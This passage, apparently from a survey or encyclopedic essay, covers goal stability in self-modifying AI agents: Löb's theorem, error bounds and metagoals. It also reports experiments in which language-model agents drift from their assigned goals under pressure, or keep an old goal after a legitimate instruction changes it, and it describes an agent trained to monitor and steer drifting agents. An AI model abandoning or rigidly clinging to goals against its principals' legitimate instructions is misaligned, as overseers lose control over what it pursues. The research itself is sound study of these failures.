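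Even if the argument is sound, it only explains why an agent that already has a fixed goal would protect it, not why an agent would come to have one. People's goals change over their lives, often with their approval, and this has not stopped them from becoming capable planners. They can pursue a short-term goal with great skill without arranging their whole lives around a permanent one. An artificial agent might do the same, and might also remain open to persuasion.

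One reply is that unstable goals tend to become stable because conflict between them is wasteful. Suppose the reviewing agent wants its reports to be accurate on weekdays and to attract attention at weekends. Every Saturday it rewrites them to be more exciting, and every Monday it corrects them. Each day it would like to make its current goal permanent. Even a compromise, such as accurate reports with lively titles, could be better by both standards than endless rewriting. This gives the agent a motive to settle on one goal, but it also needs the foresight and power to do so. People can have conflicts like this for decades without resolving them.

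Another possibility is that a system trained on many tasks learns many values, each of which matters in certain situations. In a new situation, its existing values may give little guidance, and it may be better off adopting a new value. It could test the new value for conflicts with the old ones and limit it where they clash. On this view, changing values is sometimes a normal part of learning, so a rule like e would block useful changes as well as harmful ones.

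A designer can also give an agent a fixed goal that leaves room for learning. Suppose the agent's goal is to do what people want, and it treats its current view of what they want as a belief that could be wrong. New evidence then changes the belief but not the goal. A realistic agent with this goal has a reason to keep learning, whereas one whose learning process simply replaced its utility function would want to prevent the replacement. But the designer still has to define "what people want", and the agent would protect a mistaken definition as firmly as a correct one.

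### Trusting a successor

Everitt and colleagues assume that their agents know what each modification would do. A real agent has to work this out, and its designers could require it to do so by proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposed Gödel machine, for instance, may rewrite any part of its code once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff identified a difficulty for agents that rely on proof.

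Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system T, which includes ordinary arithmetic, and acts only when T proves that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same policy. It cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor is useful precisely for finding actions that the agent has not thought of. So it needs a general argument:

- The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
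- If T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
- Therefore every action that the successor takes will be safe.

The second step is the problem. Write □P for "T proves P". The agent needs T to prove □P → P whenever P states that some action is safe. But Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that

if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The agent could therefore establish the second step for an action only if T already proved that the action was safe. If it established the step for every action, T would prove that every action was safe, including the dangerous ones.

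Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □P → P, and add "not P" to T as an assumption. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove P. It also proves that if T does not prove P, then adding "not P" to T creates no contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since "not P" contradicts T, T proves P.

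The agent could avoid the obstacle by using a stronger system that adds to T the assumption that everything T proves is true. It could then trust a successor that used T. But each successor would have to use a weaker system than the agent that approved it. If the first agent started with five layers of such assumptions, each generation would lose one, and the fifth successor would be left with only T.

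Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but thought these only partly solved the underlying problem. They also left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself. An agent that insists on proof might keep its goals unchanged and turn down every improvement to its reasoning, so the obstacle does not show that an agent's goals will change. It is also unclear how much the obstacle matters to agents that, like people, accept good evidence in place of proof.

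An agent with the rule e does not need such a proof for an ordinary change of attitudes, because it can only enter states that its rules allow. The problem would return if the agent rewrote the mechanism that makes its rules binding, because it would then have to decide whether the new mechanism would still enforce e.

### How small errors can grow

The theorem about realistic agents also assumes perfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, replaced this with a weaker standard. They call an agent an ε-optimiser if its choice has an expected discounted utility within ε of the best available. They then asked how much an agent that met this standard at the start could lose by step t if it was free to rewrite itself. The expected loss in future utility, counted from step t, is at most

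min(ε/γ^{t−1}, 1/(1 − γ)).

The first term follows from discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^{t−1}δ at the first step. The agent may lose up to ε by its initial calculation, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^{t−1}. The second term is the most utility that any agent could obtain from that step onwards. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bound grows like this:

| Step | Largest possible loss, out of 10 |
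|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.36 |
| 41 | 6.77 |
| 45 onwards | 10 |

Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come within a factor of γ of this bound. In their construction, a good action earns 1 and a bad action earns 0. With the figures above, the agent takes the good action for 44 steps, installing a new policy each time, and then takes the bad action forever. Valued at the first step, the loss from step 45 onwards is 0.9^44 × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the allowed 0.1. Valued at step 45, the same loss is 10, which is all the agent could still have earned.

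An agent that met the same standard at every step would always stay within ε of the best. But a successor that the first policy accepts might not meet the standard itself. Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. With the same ε, the bound reaches its maximum at step 6 for γ = 0.5 and at step 689 for γ = 0.99.

Other imperfections do not get worse in this way. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, its loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) however long it runs. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. Tětek and colleagues give similar fixed bounds for agents with inaccurate beliefs or the wrong discount factor. An agent with any of these flaws still chooses the best successor by its own slightly mistaken standards, so it never installs one that is worse by those standards.

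These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that real agents will decline this badly. They assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. The decline is also harmless by the agent's own standards if the discount factor expresses how much it really cares about the future. The decline matters when designers care about the distant future and use discounting only to make the calculation manageable.

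So an imperfect optimiser, unlike a perfect one, has a use for protective rules. It could require every new policy to be within ε of the best when it takes effect. But Tětek and colleagues note that an agent's reasoning about its own limits is subject to the same errors as the rest of its reasoning, so the agent might misjudge whether a policy meets this requirement. A rule against changing policies at all would be much easier to check, but it would rule out improvements and would help only if the original policy remained good at every later step.

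### Metagoals

Goertzel divides his metagoals, or goals about how other goals should change, into two series. One is for goal stability, which he compares to Rawls's reflective equilibrium, and the other is for gradual change. Each series has three versions. In the first, the metagoal is meant to stay constant. In the second, it may evolve gradually. In the third, the metric, which measures how far apart two sets of goals are, may evolve gradually too.

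The stability metagoals rely on the contraction mapping theorem, which requires revision to bring different starting points closer together. For gradual change, Goertzel uses either this theorem or Schauder's theorem, which requires only that the revision procedure F be continuous and map a non-empty, convex and compact set into itself. (Roughly, a convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points, and "compact" generalises "closed and bounded".) Schauder's theorem guarantees that revision leaves at least one point unchanged, but there may be several such points, and repeated revision may not lead to any of them.

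For example, let x be the weight from 0 to 1 that an agent gives to accuracy, and let each revision replace x with 1 − x. The point 0.5 stays fixed, but an agent that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.8, then back to 0.2, and so on forever. Repeated revision never takes it to 0.5, so it has to search for that point. Goertzel therefore turns to constructive methods, which divide up the possibilities and look for a point that revision changes by less than a chosen amount. He expects this search to require a good deal of self-understanding, since the agent has to predict how it would revise itself from many different starting points.

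A limit on how fast an agent's goals can change does not limit the total change. If the weight on accuracy may fall by 0.01 per revision, it can go from 1 to 0 in 100 revisions. If the agent may also loosen its measure of change, so that each permitted step is 10% larger than the last, 26 revisions are enough. In both cases, every step would look gradual compared with the one before. To prevent this, an agent would also have to compare its goals with a fixed starting point.

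In Doyle's classification, a metagoal is a standing intention about the agent's own structure, but it is problematic because the agent has to work out how to achieve it. It is more like the intention to keep one's political opinions consistent than the rule about Tuesdays. An agent can fail to achieve a metagoal or give it up for something more important, but it always obeys a constitutive intention while it has one. Goertzel suggests hybrid metagoals that allow gradual change when conditions are favourable, fall back on stability when the agent is very uncertain, and sometimes permit faster change.

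A metagoal and laws of thought could work together. The metagoal "Let my goals change gradually" is too vague to be a law of thought, but "the next state's weight on accuracy differs from the present weight by at most 0.01" could be one if the agent can read its own weights. The agent would use the metagoal to choose such rules, and the rules would make each step automatic. The agent would still need some way to keep both, because Goertzel's metagoals guide an agent only while it has them.

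### Goal drift in language-model agents

Experiments on language models have studied a different way of losing a goal, called goal drift. An agent can begin a long task with clear instructions and gradually stop following them. Its weights and code stay the same during the task, and only its context (the text it receives as input, including the record of its earlier actions) changes. So goal drift is not self-modification in the sense of the theorems above, and it can happen without the agent deciding to change its goal.

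Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the input, gave the agent the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The available stocks forced it to choose between the two. In one set of runs, the agent received emails and news reports over 30 simulated quarters that pressed it towards the other goal but never directly told it to change.

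The main score compares each run with a baseline run in which the agent faces no pressure. If the agent in the baseline run puts 80% of its available money into stocks that fit its goal, and 60% under pressure, its drift score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A second score measures drift through inaction, in which the agent fails to sell stocks that no longer fit its goal.

When the prompt only stated the goal, the models told to maximise profit had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted most from the profit goal, with scores above 0.9. Drift fell sharply when the prompt told the agent that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the alternative. Messages that appealed to helpfulness, for instance by describing the needs of pension funds, were more effective than blunt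 demands for a change.

In another test, the agent first had to pursue profit as a means of reducing emissions later, then notice when to switch to reducing them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still switched successfully after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Its purchases never drifted from the goal in 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell a few old holdings. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. All four models drifted more after a longer first phase, and more through inaction than through action.

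Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents were losing track of a distant instruction. They replaced the first phase with a meaningless message of the same length, and drift was mostly much lower. When they kept the messages to the agents but replaced the agents' replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

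Newer models resisted direct pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with models including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They scored drift from the agent's current holdings, so that it could recover from a mistake:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that do not) / total budget.

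An agent scores 0 if it invests everything according to its goal and 1 if it invests everything against it. Over 30 steps of pressure, every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at essentially 0.

Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash set to reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a harder version, in which the earlier agent had also failed to make a planned switch after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. The others generally invested new money correctly but did not sell the old holdings.

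The system prompt contained the goal throughout these runs, much as e keeps g in every state, but this was not enough to make the agents act on it. The takeover test also shows that a successor can inherit a record of behaviour as well as a goal, and that the record may have more influence. No one gave the agents a chance to rewrite their goals and asked them to weigh the consequences, so the results neither confirm nor refute Omohundro's argument. The goals also came from prompts, and Arike and colleagues caution that goals acquired in training may behave differently.

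Resistance to drift depended on the setting. In a second simulation, Menon and colleagues told the agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency-room queue, and pressed them to rank patients by medical need instead. The drift score was the proportion of possible ordering errors the agent made. When the newer models took over from a drifting GPT-4o mini, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift afterwards. Low drift in this test indicates persistence rather than good judgement, since it means the agent kept ranking patients by insurance while critically ill ones died in the queue.

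An agent can also drift by keeping a goal after being told to change it. In another trading test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to emissions after 15 steps and let the same model continue. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed because they consistently kept pursuing profit, perhaps without registering the new instruction. An experiment on goal stability therefore has to specify whether the agent should keep its first goal or follow its latest legitimate instruction.

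*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes training a separate agent to watch the working models and steer them back when they drift, while leaving the working models' weights unchanged. Because this safeguard does not depend on a working agent's own rules, the agent cannot weaken it by dropping one of them. But Goertzel doubts that one AI system can reliably guard another at human level or beyond, because the guardian also needs suitable goals and has to keep them.
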